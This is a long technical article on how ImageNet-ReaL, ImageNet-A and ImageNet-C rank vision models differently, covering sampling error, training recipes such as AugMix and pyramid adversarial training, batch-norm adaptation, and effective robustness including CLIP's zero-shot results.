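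The top four models on ReaL lie within 0.2 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. SigLIP 2's lead of 0.1 points is about 47 images, and rounding could account for much of it. But the same four models differ by up to 7.7 points on ImageNet-A and 10.4 on ImageNet-C, far more than chance would explain.

ImageNet-C's sampling error is harder to calculate because a model that fails on one of the 75 versions of a photograph is more likely to fail on the others. In the worst case, a model would get all 75 right or all 75 wrong, and the test would be no more informative than one with 50,000 separate pictures. Even then, an mCE of 25 would be uncertain by less than half a point either way.

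### Comparing models on the same pictures

The calculation above is too conservative for two models tested on the same pictures. Some pictures are hard for almost every model, and if a new test set happened to contain more of them, both scores would fall, but the difference between the scores would change much less.

A *paired comparison* takes this into account by ignoring every picture that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose model 1 alone is right on b pictures and model 2 alone is right on c. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If b and c are similar, its 95% margin is about:

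1.96 × √(b + c) / n

If two models are each right on 90% of ReaL's pictures and their errors are independent, exactly one of them would be right on 18% of the pictures, and the margin would be 0.38 points, as before. If exactly one is right on only 6%, the margin falls to 0.22 points. A lead of 0.3 points would then be hard to attribute to chance, but a lead of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

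Real models make many of the same errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the strongest of the time. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% that independent errors would produce. Only one of the two was right on the other 15%, instead of 38%, which makes the margin of error on the difference between their scores more than a third narrower.

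Pairing should help most when one model is clearly stronger. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) finds that, on ImageNet, weaker models rarely classify an image correctly when a stronger model gets it wrong, and that this becomes rarer as the stronger model's accuracy increases.

A paired comparison needs each model's answer to every picture, and a table of scores doesn't contain those. With only the table to go on, it is safer to use the wider margins. By that standard, the 11 disagreements divide as follows:

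- Six are too large to be chance. They are Franca and Web-DINO, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and AM-RADIO, PEcore and DINOv3, EVA-CLIP and AIMv2, and EVA-CLIP and Web-DINO.
- Four could be chance, because one of the conflicting scores is nearly tied. For example, ReaL prefers SigLIP 2 to PEcore by 0.1 points, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C clearly prefer PEcore.
- AM-RADIO and DINOv2 are a borderline case. AM-RADIO leads by 0.4 points on ReaL, just outside the margin, and DINOv2 has a clearly better mCE.

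In five of the six cases of clear disagreement, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C rank the two models in opposite orders. The exception is Franca and Web-DINO, which ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C rank the same way and ReaL ranks the other way. ReaL is involved in fewer clear disagreements partly because its scores are so close together that often neither model is clearly ahead.

These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of pictures. Training a second probe or correcting the labels could also change the scores, so a difference that passes this test may still disappear after either change.

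### Small gaps on ReaL, large gaps on ImageNet-A

ReaL scores can also fall in a narrow range for models that aren't linear probes. BAAI, the Beijing institute that developed EVA-02, lists results for two versions of the model that it trained further on ImageNet's labels. The larger version scores 91.1% on ReaL and 87.7% on ImageNet-A, while the smaller one scores 90.8% and 78.1%. Both tests rank the larger version higher, but it makes only 3% fewer errors than the smaller one on ReaL, compared with 44% fewer on ImageNet-A.

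A model can also lead on ReaL and still be well behind on ImageNet-A. Siméoni and colleagues quote results for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained on billions of labelled pictures. It scored 90.9% on ReaL, higher than any of the nine models in the table, but its 83.8% on ImageNet-A is below the scores of PEcore, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Its developers used a slightly different procedure, so the ReaL lead may not be meaningful, but the five-point gap to PEcore on ImageNet-A is probably too large for the procedure to explain.

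### What do larger studies find?

Other studies from 2025 cover more models, though none of those below includes all three tests. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compared 12 ResNet-50s, each trained with a different self-supervised method, again using linear probes. Accuracy on the original labels had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with ReaL accuracy, but only about 0.6 with ImageNet-A accuracy. Calculated from the paper's published ranks, the rank correlation between ReaL and ImageNet-A is about 0.76, not far from the 0.85 for the nine newer models.

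However, this sample is weak evidence about ImageNet-A, because all 12 models have the same architecture as the networks used to filter its pictures. Their scores run from 1.1% to 3.3%, not far above chance. Many of the ranks depend on differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which are within sampling error. One model, OBoW, ranks seventh on ReaL and first on ImageNet-A. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.87. Ozbulak and colleagues note that OBoW's ImageNet-A result isn't characteristic of the model's overall performance.

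*BioBench* (2025) examines a different question, whether ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on nine tasks with scientific images, but it also finds weaker agreement among strong models. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 46 models and 0.42 among those with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

We would expect some of this weakening from statistics alone. Almost any test will put AlexNet and DINOv3 in the right order, and including such easy pairs in a sample raises the correlation. When all the models are close together, small differences and chance decide more of the ranks, so the correlation falls even if the relationship between the tests is unchanged. Siméoni and colleagues compared only strong models, with accuracies between 84.8% and 89.3% on the original labels. A sample that included older networks would probably show higher correlations.

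This helps reconcile the DINOv3 table with more reassuring findings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can justify, concludes that ImageNet rankings stay largely consistent across scoring methods, including those that use several labels per picture. The size of the gains does change, as Beyer and colleagues found. Much of the evidence the paper cites dates from 2019 and 2020, when researchers compared models of widely differing strength.

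### The answer depends on the models in the sample

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), evaluated 326 models on nine qualities. It measured corruption robustness as average accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on clean pictures. It did not use ImageNet-A or ReaL. Its measure of robustness to other shifts combines accuracy on five test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and silhouettes, also divided by clean accuracy.

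Most of the nine qualities tended to improve together across the 326 models, so a model that is good in one respect is usually good in others. But corruption robustness and robustness to other shifts can still favour different models:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Share kept under corruption (%) | Share kept under other shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 51 | 50 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 76 | 76 | 104 |
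| EVA-02-B/14 | 88 | 81 | 86 |

CLIP is more robust than ResNet-50 to both corruption and the other shifts. EVA-02 keeps more of its accuracy than CLIP under corruption, but CLIP keeps more under the other shifts. The share CLIP keeps can exceed 100% because some of the shifted test sets have fewer classes to choose from.

The same split appears in averages. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 image-text models with models that used the same image networks but learned from labels. Under the other shifts, the image-text models kept an average of 100% of their clean accuracy, while the label-trained models kept 56%. Under corruption, the image-text models kept 60% and the label-trained models kept 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reasons for this split have to do with how the models learned.

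Hesse and colleagues also show how much a correlation can depend on which models are in the sample. An earlier study had found that adversarial robustness correlates with corruption robustness. Hesse and colleagues found the same in a smaller set of models similar to that study's, with a correlation of 0.65, but found no significant correlation across all 326 models (p = 0.84). The relationship was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, though only in those trained on ImageNet-1k, not the larger ImageNet-21k.

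A similar reversal could be hidden in the nine-model table, which mixes image-text models, self-supervised models and one model trained to imitate others. Its correlations may not apply to a different set of models, such as convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

Rankings can change even within a single type of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on effects such as snow and a cartoon style at increasing strengths, and finds that for some effects the order of the models depends on the strength. The gaps between models also grow as the cartoon style gets stronger. Two models with the same mCE may likewise differ in how well they handle mild and thick fog.

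Public data allow a much larger comparison of ReaL and ImageNet-A. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* describes result files for every model with trained weights in timm, a widely used library of image classifiers. Hugging Face updated these files in October 2025 and checked the results across several software versions. According to BAAI, the files cover the original labels, ReaL, ImageNet-A and three other test sets. That list does not include ImageNet-C, so each model would have to be tested on it separately.

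## Why does a change in training raise one score and not the others?

A change in training raises one score and not another mainly because each test alters something different. Training on distorted pictures, for example, greatly improves scores on ImageNet-C but barely affects those on ImageNet-A. Comparing finished models such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 can't show this clearly, because the models differ in many ways at once. It is more informative to change one part of a single network's training and see which scores change.

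### One network, several recipes

By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had run many experiments of this kind for *Natural Adversarial Examples* and *The Many Faces of Robustness*, most of them with ResNet-50. Besides AugMix and DeepAugment, they tried style transfer, which repaints the training pictures with textures from works of art; *pretraining*, which is training on other data before ImageNet-1k; and squeeze-and-excitation, a module that lets a network adjust its features using information from the whole picture.

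| Network and change | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 53.8 | 94.0 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 74.6 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, squeeze-and-excitation | 77.6 | 68.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k pretraining | 77.6 | 65.8 | 11.4 |
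| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 44.5 | 11.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 82.2 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Training ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix cuts its mCE by 23 points, but the network correctly classifies only about 130 more of ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures. Style transfer cuts mCE by 7 points and has no measurable effect on ImageNet-A accuracy. The table shows a drop of 0.2 points, while *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports a rise of 0.13, and both are within sampling error.

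AugMix and ImageNet-21k pretraining bring ResNet-50 to almost the same ImageNet accuracy and almost the same mCE, but the pretrained network correctly classifies three times as many ImageNet-A images. The two methods also differ in which corruptions they help with most. AugMix lowers the corruption error on motion blur from 78 to 59, while pretraining lowers it to 68. Pretraining does better on pixelation, with an error of 54 compared with 60 for AugMix.

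On ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A rank the training changes in opposite orders. Augmentation beats pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures by 7 points of mCE on ImageNet-C, but trails it by 34 points on ImageNet-A.

Adversarial training made both scores worse, but it also cut ordinary accuracy by 22 points, so it mostly produced a weaker classifier. The network made more mistakes than AlexNet on fog, contrast and brightness, but fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50 on pixelation and frosted glass.

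Some augmentations help on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues report 4.4% for Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, 6.6% for Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, and 7.3% for CutMix, which pastes a region of one picture into another. These gains are smaller than the gain from training on ImageNet-21k.

### Changed textures and unusual scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of change each method prepares a network for. Several augmentations help when a test changes textures and *local image statistics* (the relationships between neighbouring pixels that make a picture look grainy, sharp or washed out), as ImageNet-C does. ImageNet-A's photographs have mostly normal local statistics, but the objects are often small or in odd surroundings, such as a stingray on a beach. Learning to ignore grain doesn't teach a network to recognise these objects.

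*The Many Faces of Robustness* sums up which methods helped on which test, in what the paper calls a "highly simplified account":

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Self-attention | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Diverse augmentation | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pretraining | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

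"No" means the experiments gave no clear evidence of a benefit. "Self-attention" here covers modules such as squeeze-and-excitation. All four methods help on ImageNet-C, so you can't tell from an improved mCE which of them a model used.

ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, helps test the explanation. It is a natural shift, like ImageNet-A, but it changes textures, like ImageNet-C. Augmentation should therefore help on ImageNet-R if texture matters, but fail if the important difference is between synthetic and natural shifts. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered it only to 62.8%. On ImageNet-A, pretraining helped much more than augmentation.

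Augmentation also failed on a shift that changes what is in the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France, where buildings look different. The error rate of a ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. With augmentation, the French error rates were between 55.4% and 59.3%.

The other half of the explanation, that larger networks and more varied data help with unusual scenes, is less certain. A ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365, a large collection of scenes, scored only 1.56% on ImageNet-A, so adding a different kind of data is not enough. Changing the architecture can raise the score more than training on ImageNet-21k does. Replacing ResNet-50's building blocks with Res2Net blocks, which process features at several scales, raised its score to 14.6%. These blocks might help with small objects, but that is a guess based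 on their design.

Better recognition of small objects can't fully explain the gain from pretraining either. In the clothing test, ImageNet-21k pretraining raised a ResNet-50's score on small items only from 39.4 to 40.0 out of 100. If the same holds for ImageNet-A, most of the improvement there has another cause.

### Adjusting a network without retraining it

If ImageNet-C mainly disturbs image statistics, correcting those statistics should recover some accuracy without teaching the network anything about objects. This is easy in many convolutional networks because they use *batch normalisation*, which subtracts each internal feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. The average and standard deviation normally come from the training pictures, so they no longer match the features when every picture is foggy.

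Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated these numbers from unlabelled corrupted pictures. When they had only a few pictures, they mixed the old average with the new one:

μ_adapted = N/(N + n) × μ_training + n/(N + n) × μ_corrupted

Here n is the number of corrupted pictures, and N sets how much the training average counts. The same adjustment applies to the variance, and all the network's learned weights stay unchanged.

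ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when the adjustment used all the pictures with the same corruption and severity. It fell to 65.0 with eight pictures and to 71.4 with one. All 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tested improved, often by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result with 32 pictures, which raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

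The adjusted ResNet-50 has a better mCE than one trained with AugMix, although it has learned nothing new about objects. This is good evidence that part of ImageNet-C's difficulty comes from shifted statistics. However, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points, and the full adjustment recovers only 11.5 of them.

Combining the adjustment with other methods gives a clue to how those methods work:

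| Network | mCE without adjustment | mCE with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 51.7 | 51.6 |

The adjustment helps a network trained with AugMix as much as it helps an ordinary one, so AugMix probably doesn't work mainly by correcting averages and variances. The adjustment doesn't help a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Pretraining at that scale may already have made the network's features stable under these corruptions, perhaps because many of those pictures were blurred or heavily compressed.

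The adjustment requires knowing which pictures share a corruption, and the usual test does not provide that information. Schneider and colleagues argue that having it is realistic in many settings, such as a car driving through a sandstorm. ImageNet-A's photographs have no shared corruption, so the adjustment should help much less there if the texture explanation is right.

### All three scores under one change

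Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, report ReaL alongside the other two tests. They trained ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet-1k with different recipes. Their adversarial training differs from the version that failed above because the network also keeps learning from unaltered pictures. It minimises

loss(x) + λ × max over δ of loss(x + δ)

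where x is a training picture, δ is a change designed to mislead the network, and λ sets how much the altered picture counts. In ordinary *pixel* training, δ changes each pixel separately by a small amount. In *pyramid* training, δ also contains stronger changes to whole squares of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. These resemble changes of lighting, so they can be large without destroying the object.

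| Training of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.8 | 78.3 | 8.0 | 74.1 |
| CutMix | 75.5 | 80.5 | 14.8 | 64.1 |
| Mixup | 77.8 | 82.9 | 12.2 | 61.8 |
| RandAugment recipe | 79.9 | 85.1 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| with random pyramid changes | 80.1 | 85.0 | 19.2 | 52.5 |
| with pixel adversarial training | 80.4 | 85.8 | 19.2 | 47.7 |
| with pyramid adversarial training | 81.7 | 86.8 | 23.0 | 45.0 |
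| RandAugment recipe, fine-tuned on larger pictures | 81.4 | 86.4 | 26.2 | 58.2 |

(RandAugment applies a random choice of standard edits, and the recipe also includes other measures against overfitting.)

CutMix beats Mixup on ImageNet-A but loses on the other tests. Its advantage on ImageNet-A may come from pasting part of one picture into another, which could get the network used to objects that fill only part of a busy frame. Herrmann and colleagues did not test that explanation. Random pyramid changes and pixel adversarial training lead to the same ImageNet-A score, but only the adversarial training improves mCE.

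Pyramid training improves all three scores. Herrmann and colleagues suggest a reason, based on maps of the networks' attention. The pixel-trained network's attention is concentrated on the region it identifies as the object, which is harmful if that region is wrong, while the pyramid-trained network's attention is spread more evenly over ImageNet-A pictures. The maps are consistent with the scores, but they don't prove that broader attention caused the improvement.

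In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reduced the computation the method needs by learning one pattern of changes for the whole dataset. On a smaller transformer, the shared pattern did 2.6 points better on ImageNet-A than a quick version of the original method, but 0.6 points worse on ImageNet-C.

Larger pictures produced the sharpest disagreement between scores in the table. Fine-tuning the RandAugment network on pictures of 384 by 384 pixels, up from 224 by 224, raised its ImageNet-A score by 8.7 points and its ReaL score by 1.2, but made its mCE 5.7 points worse. More pixels should help the network recognise ImageNet-A's small objects. But the official ImageNet-C pictures are already cropped to 224 by 224, so enlarging them adds no detail and may make the corruption look unfamiliar to the network. The fine-tuning itself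 might also have weakened the network's tolerance of corruption, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Unlike the other two scores, the ReaL score closely follows ordinary accuracy. In all eight rows, it is between 4.9 and 5.5 points above the score on the original labels, so it adds little to what ordinary accuracy shows about these recipes. We would expect this, because the recipes mostly change how well the network recognises objects. The gap between the two scores changes when training affects how closely a network fits the way ImageNet was labelled, as in the very long training runs of Beyer and colleagues.

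One result doesn't fit the texture explanation neatly. *Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training, and Herrmann and colleagues normally switch off the same parts for a picture and its altered copy. When they turned dropout off for the altered copies, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 47.7% to 52.3%, but mCE worsened from 45.0 to 54.7 and ImageNet-A accuracy fell from 23.0% to 14.1%. Evidently a network can become more tolerant of artistic textures while becoming less tolerant of noise or fog, even though both involve local image statistics.

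### Which score gained most?

Comparing gains across tests is harder than it looks, as an experiment with a different optimiser shows. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, used *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which leaves the pictures alone and changes how the network learns from them. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

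min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

| | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 46.6 |
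| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 79.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Reduction in errors | 21% | 27% | 19% |

The ImageNet-C column gives average accuracy over 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning, so it isn't comparable with mCE.

SAM raised accuracy by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.4 on ReaL. Chen and colleagues conclude that it improves robustness even more than clean accuracy, because the number of correct answers grew by 21% on ImageNet-C and by only 7% on ordinary ImageNet. But the number of errors fell by 19% on ImageNet-C, 21% on ordinary ImageNet and 27% on ReaL. Whether SAM improved robustness more than clean accuracy therefore depends on whether we compare correct answers or errors.

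### Fine-tuning on one test and scoring on another

More recent experiments train networks on the test sets themselves. For Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, the aim was to find out what a network loses when it specialises. They took a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k, fine-tuned it on one ImageNet variant for ten epochs and tested it on the others. The last two columns below show what happened when they averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. These figures come from the revised version of February 2025, and ImageNet-C scores are again average accuracy:

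| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-A, averaged weights (%) | ImageNet-C, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 | 56.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | – | 53.5 | – | 57.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 13.9 | – | 18.7 | – |
| ObjectNet | 24.9 | 52.3 | 23.5 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 20.9 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 59.6 |
| Recht and colleagues' second test set | 25.2 | 57.4 | 21.3 | 58.0 |

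Fine-tuning the network on either ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C made it worse on the other. Fine-tuning on ObjectNet's unusual poses raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 9.9 points and lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by 3.7. At first sight, the two tests seem to require conflicting abilities.

With averaged weights, however, every gain on ImageNet-A came with a gain on ImageNet-C where both scores are available, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-C now helped on ImageNet-A. The losses therefore seem to come from the network forgetting what it had learned earlier, not from a necessary trade-off between accuracy on corrupted pictures and accuracy on unusual scenes.

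Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C also raised accuracy on the ordinary validation pictures from 79.2% to 99.8%. The network had trained on damaged copies of those same pictures, so this gain isn't generalisation.

Networks with the most pretraining data can lose the most when they are fine-tuned. After ordinary fine-tuning, models pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million pictures or on LAION-2B, which has about two billion pictures from the web, lost an average of 38 points on the other test sets. The ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1k gained 1.3 points. A linear probe limited the loss for the two web-trained models to 2 points because it leaves most of the network unchanged. Hwang and colleagues found that small fine-tuning sets make the loss worse, but they couldn't explain why web-trained models lose so much.

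Some training recipes score well on ImageNet-C partly because they edit training images in ways that resemble the test corruptions. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the AugReg recipe scored 66.5% on ImageNet-C. The LAION-2B model scored 63.0%, although it did better on ordinary ImageNet. AugReg's edits include changes in brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 test corruptions.

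### Which explanations rest on experiments?

Three things can make a training change look good on one test and weak on another: what the test alters, which reference model shaped it, and how much room its scale leaves for improvement.

Experiments show that the same change in training affects ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A differently, even when the network and its ordinary accuracy stay nearly the same. Correcting image statistics alone recovers part of the loss on ImageNet-C. There is good evidence that augmentation fails on ImageNet-A because the scenes are unusual, but this is still an inference. A direct test would check whether augmentation and pretraining help networks classify different kinds of ImageNet-A picture, such as those with small objects or misleading backgrounds.

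The reference model's influence is harder to isolate. Pyramid adversarial training improved the mCE of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 by about 8 points, but it raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 1.8 points for ResNet-50 and 5.5 for ViT-B/16. Because of ImageNet-A's filter, a ResNet-50 starts with very low accuracy, and small improvements may not show. It is also possible that transformers benefit more from the method. Since most of the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50, their results may understate how much augmentation helps other networks on ImageNet-A.

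The effect of the scale needs no experiment, because it follows from the scores. Herrmann and colleagues also tried pyramid training with ImageNet-21k pretraining and larger pictures, which gives two starting points for the same method:

| | ReaL | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only: gain in points | 1.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-1k only: reduction in errors | 11% | 7% | 14% |
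| ImageNet-21k pretraining: gain in points | 0.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining: reduction in errors | 6% | 15% | 13% |

(For ImageNet-C, the gain is the fall in mCE, and the reduction is that fall as a share of the starting mCE.)

With ImageNet-1k alone, pyramid training raised the score on ImageNet-A by three times as many points as on ReaL, but it removed a larger share of the errors on ReaL. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, both the gain in points and the share of errors removed were larger on ImageNet-A. A small gain on ReaL can therefore reflect a substantial improvement, and most ImageNet-A errors can remain even after a large gain.

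## Does a higher score show robustness, or only higher accuracy and familiar training data?

A higher score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A can come from robustness, higher ordinary accuracy, or training data that resembles the test. A model that is better at classifying ordinary pictures is usually better at classifying foggy or unusual ones too. Web-scale training data may also include many images with blur, noise or unusual scenery. This is less of a problem for ImageNet-ReaL, which is meant to measure ordinary accuracy with better labels.

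### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, from simulated fog to newly collected photographs. They defined two measures:

effective robustness: ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

relative robustness: τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The *baseline* β gives the accuracy we would expect under the shift from a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy. In the second formula, f′ is a version of model f with some change meant to make it more robust. (Relative robustness has nothing to do with relative mCE, which compares a model's increase in error with AlexNet's.)

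Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 standard models, which had learned only from ImageNet-1k and used no special robustness method. They plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its ordinary accuracy, after converting both to *logits*:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line for most natural shifts. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, the second test set that Recht and colleagues collected (r² = 1.00), and very good for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

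In an example from the paper, model A has 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% under a shift, while model B has 90% and 76%. If the baseline relates ordinary accuracy x to shifted accuracy y by logit(y) = logit(x) − 0.6, the shift multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.55. Model A's odds of 4 to 1 would then become 2.2 to 1, or 68.7% accuracy.

| | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Expected under the shift (%) | Actual (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
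|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 68.7 | 75 | +6.3 |
| Model B | 90 | 83.2 | 76 | −7.2 |

Model B is still slightly better on the shifted pictures, so we can't choose between the models by effective robustness alone. If A were a version of B with added robustness training, that training would have raised effective robustness by 13.5 points, but the training's relative robustness would be −1. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed the same pattern on a test of whether models classify neighbouring video frames consistently. Their effective robustness averaged 4.3 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

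Most of the robustness methods that Taori and colleagues examined gave no effective robustness on newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on much more data, but its effects were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the baseline, but a ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below it.

### Do gains on corruptions carry over?

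Higher accuracy can't explain every gain on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on the corruptions, compared with 13.3 for one trained directly on four of them. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

This was common. Among models that used a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. A connection is hard to detect on ImageNetV2 because nearly all models lie so close to the line that there is little variation to explain. The correlations were higher on individual frames from two video datasets, at 0.61 and 0.52.

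For ImageNet-A, the paper's appendix reports a correlation of 0.02 with average accuracy on corruptions, and no single corruption had a correlation above 0.16. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C ranked the nine models in the DINOv3 comparison fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but that figure doesn't control for ordinary accuracy. Once ordinary accuracy is controlled for, a model's robustness to corruptions hardly predicts its result on ImageNet-A.

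Even a high correlation wouldn't show that training on a corruption helps elsewhere. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. Altering the saturation of the test pictures lowered its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On the video test, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary model's by 19.

Hendrycks and colleagues replied that gains on synthetic shifts do carry over to some natural ones, namely real blur and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Higher accuracy on ordinary pictures can't explain their ImageNet-R result. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by nearly 11 points, while its error on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes barely changed, at 8.0% compared with 7.9% without them.

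Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their study and found the same thing. The ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Across all the models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 among those that used robustness methods other than adversarial training.

The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how far to generalise from them. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks", which is too strong given that their augmentations barely helped with French shopfronts or clothing. Taori and colleagues claim only that an average over many corruptions is not a comprehensive measure of natural robustness. Both groups found that augmentation usually helps little on ImageNet-A.

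### Why one straight line doesn't fit ImageNet-A

An estimate of effective robustness is only as accurate as its baseline. ImageNet-A's filter causes a sharp bend in that baseline at ResNet-50's accuracy, so a single straight line would make models near the bend look fragile and models far above it look robust.

In the scores that Taesiri and colleagues published, a straight line from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-Base on the logit scale predicts that EfficientNet-B0, with 77.69% on ImageNet, should score about 17% on ImageNet-A. It scored 7.01%, so its effective robustness would be about −10 points. The gap arises because EfficientNet-B0 is only slightly more accurate than the networks used to filter ImageNet-A, which puts it near the lowest part of the curve, and not because it is unusually fragile.

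Taori and colleagues instead fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. These follow the shape of the data better, but two problems remain. Below that accuracy, scores are too close to chance to show which models are more robust. Above it, the line is so steep that a half-point error in a model's ordinary accuracy shifts its effective robustness by 4 points or more.

### CLIP's large advantage depends on the baseline

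The steepness matters most for CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tested it *zero-shot*, using only the class names. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 77.2% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy but scores about 2% on ImageNet-A, so CLIP's effective robustness is roughly 75 points.

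Radford and colleagues then trained a linear probe on CLIP's outputs for ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while ImageNet-A accuracy fell by 1.9 points to 75.3%. On average across seven natural distribution shifts, CLIP lost most of its effective robustness.

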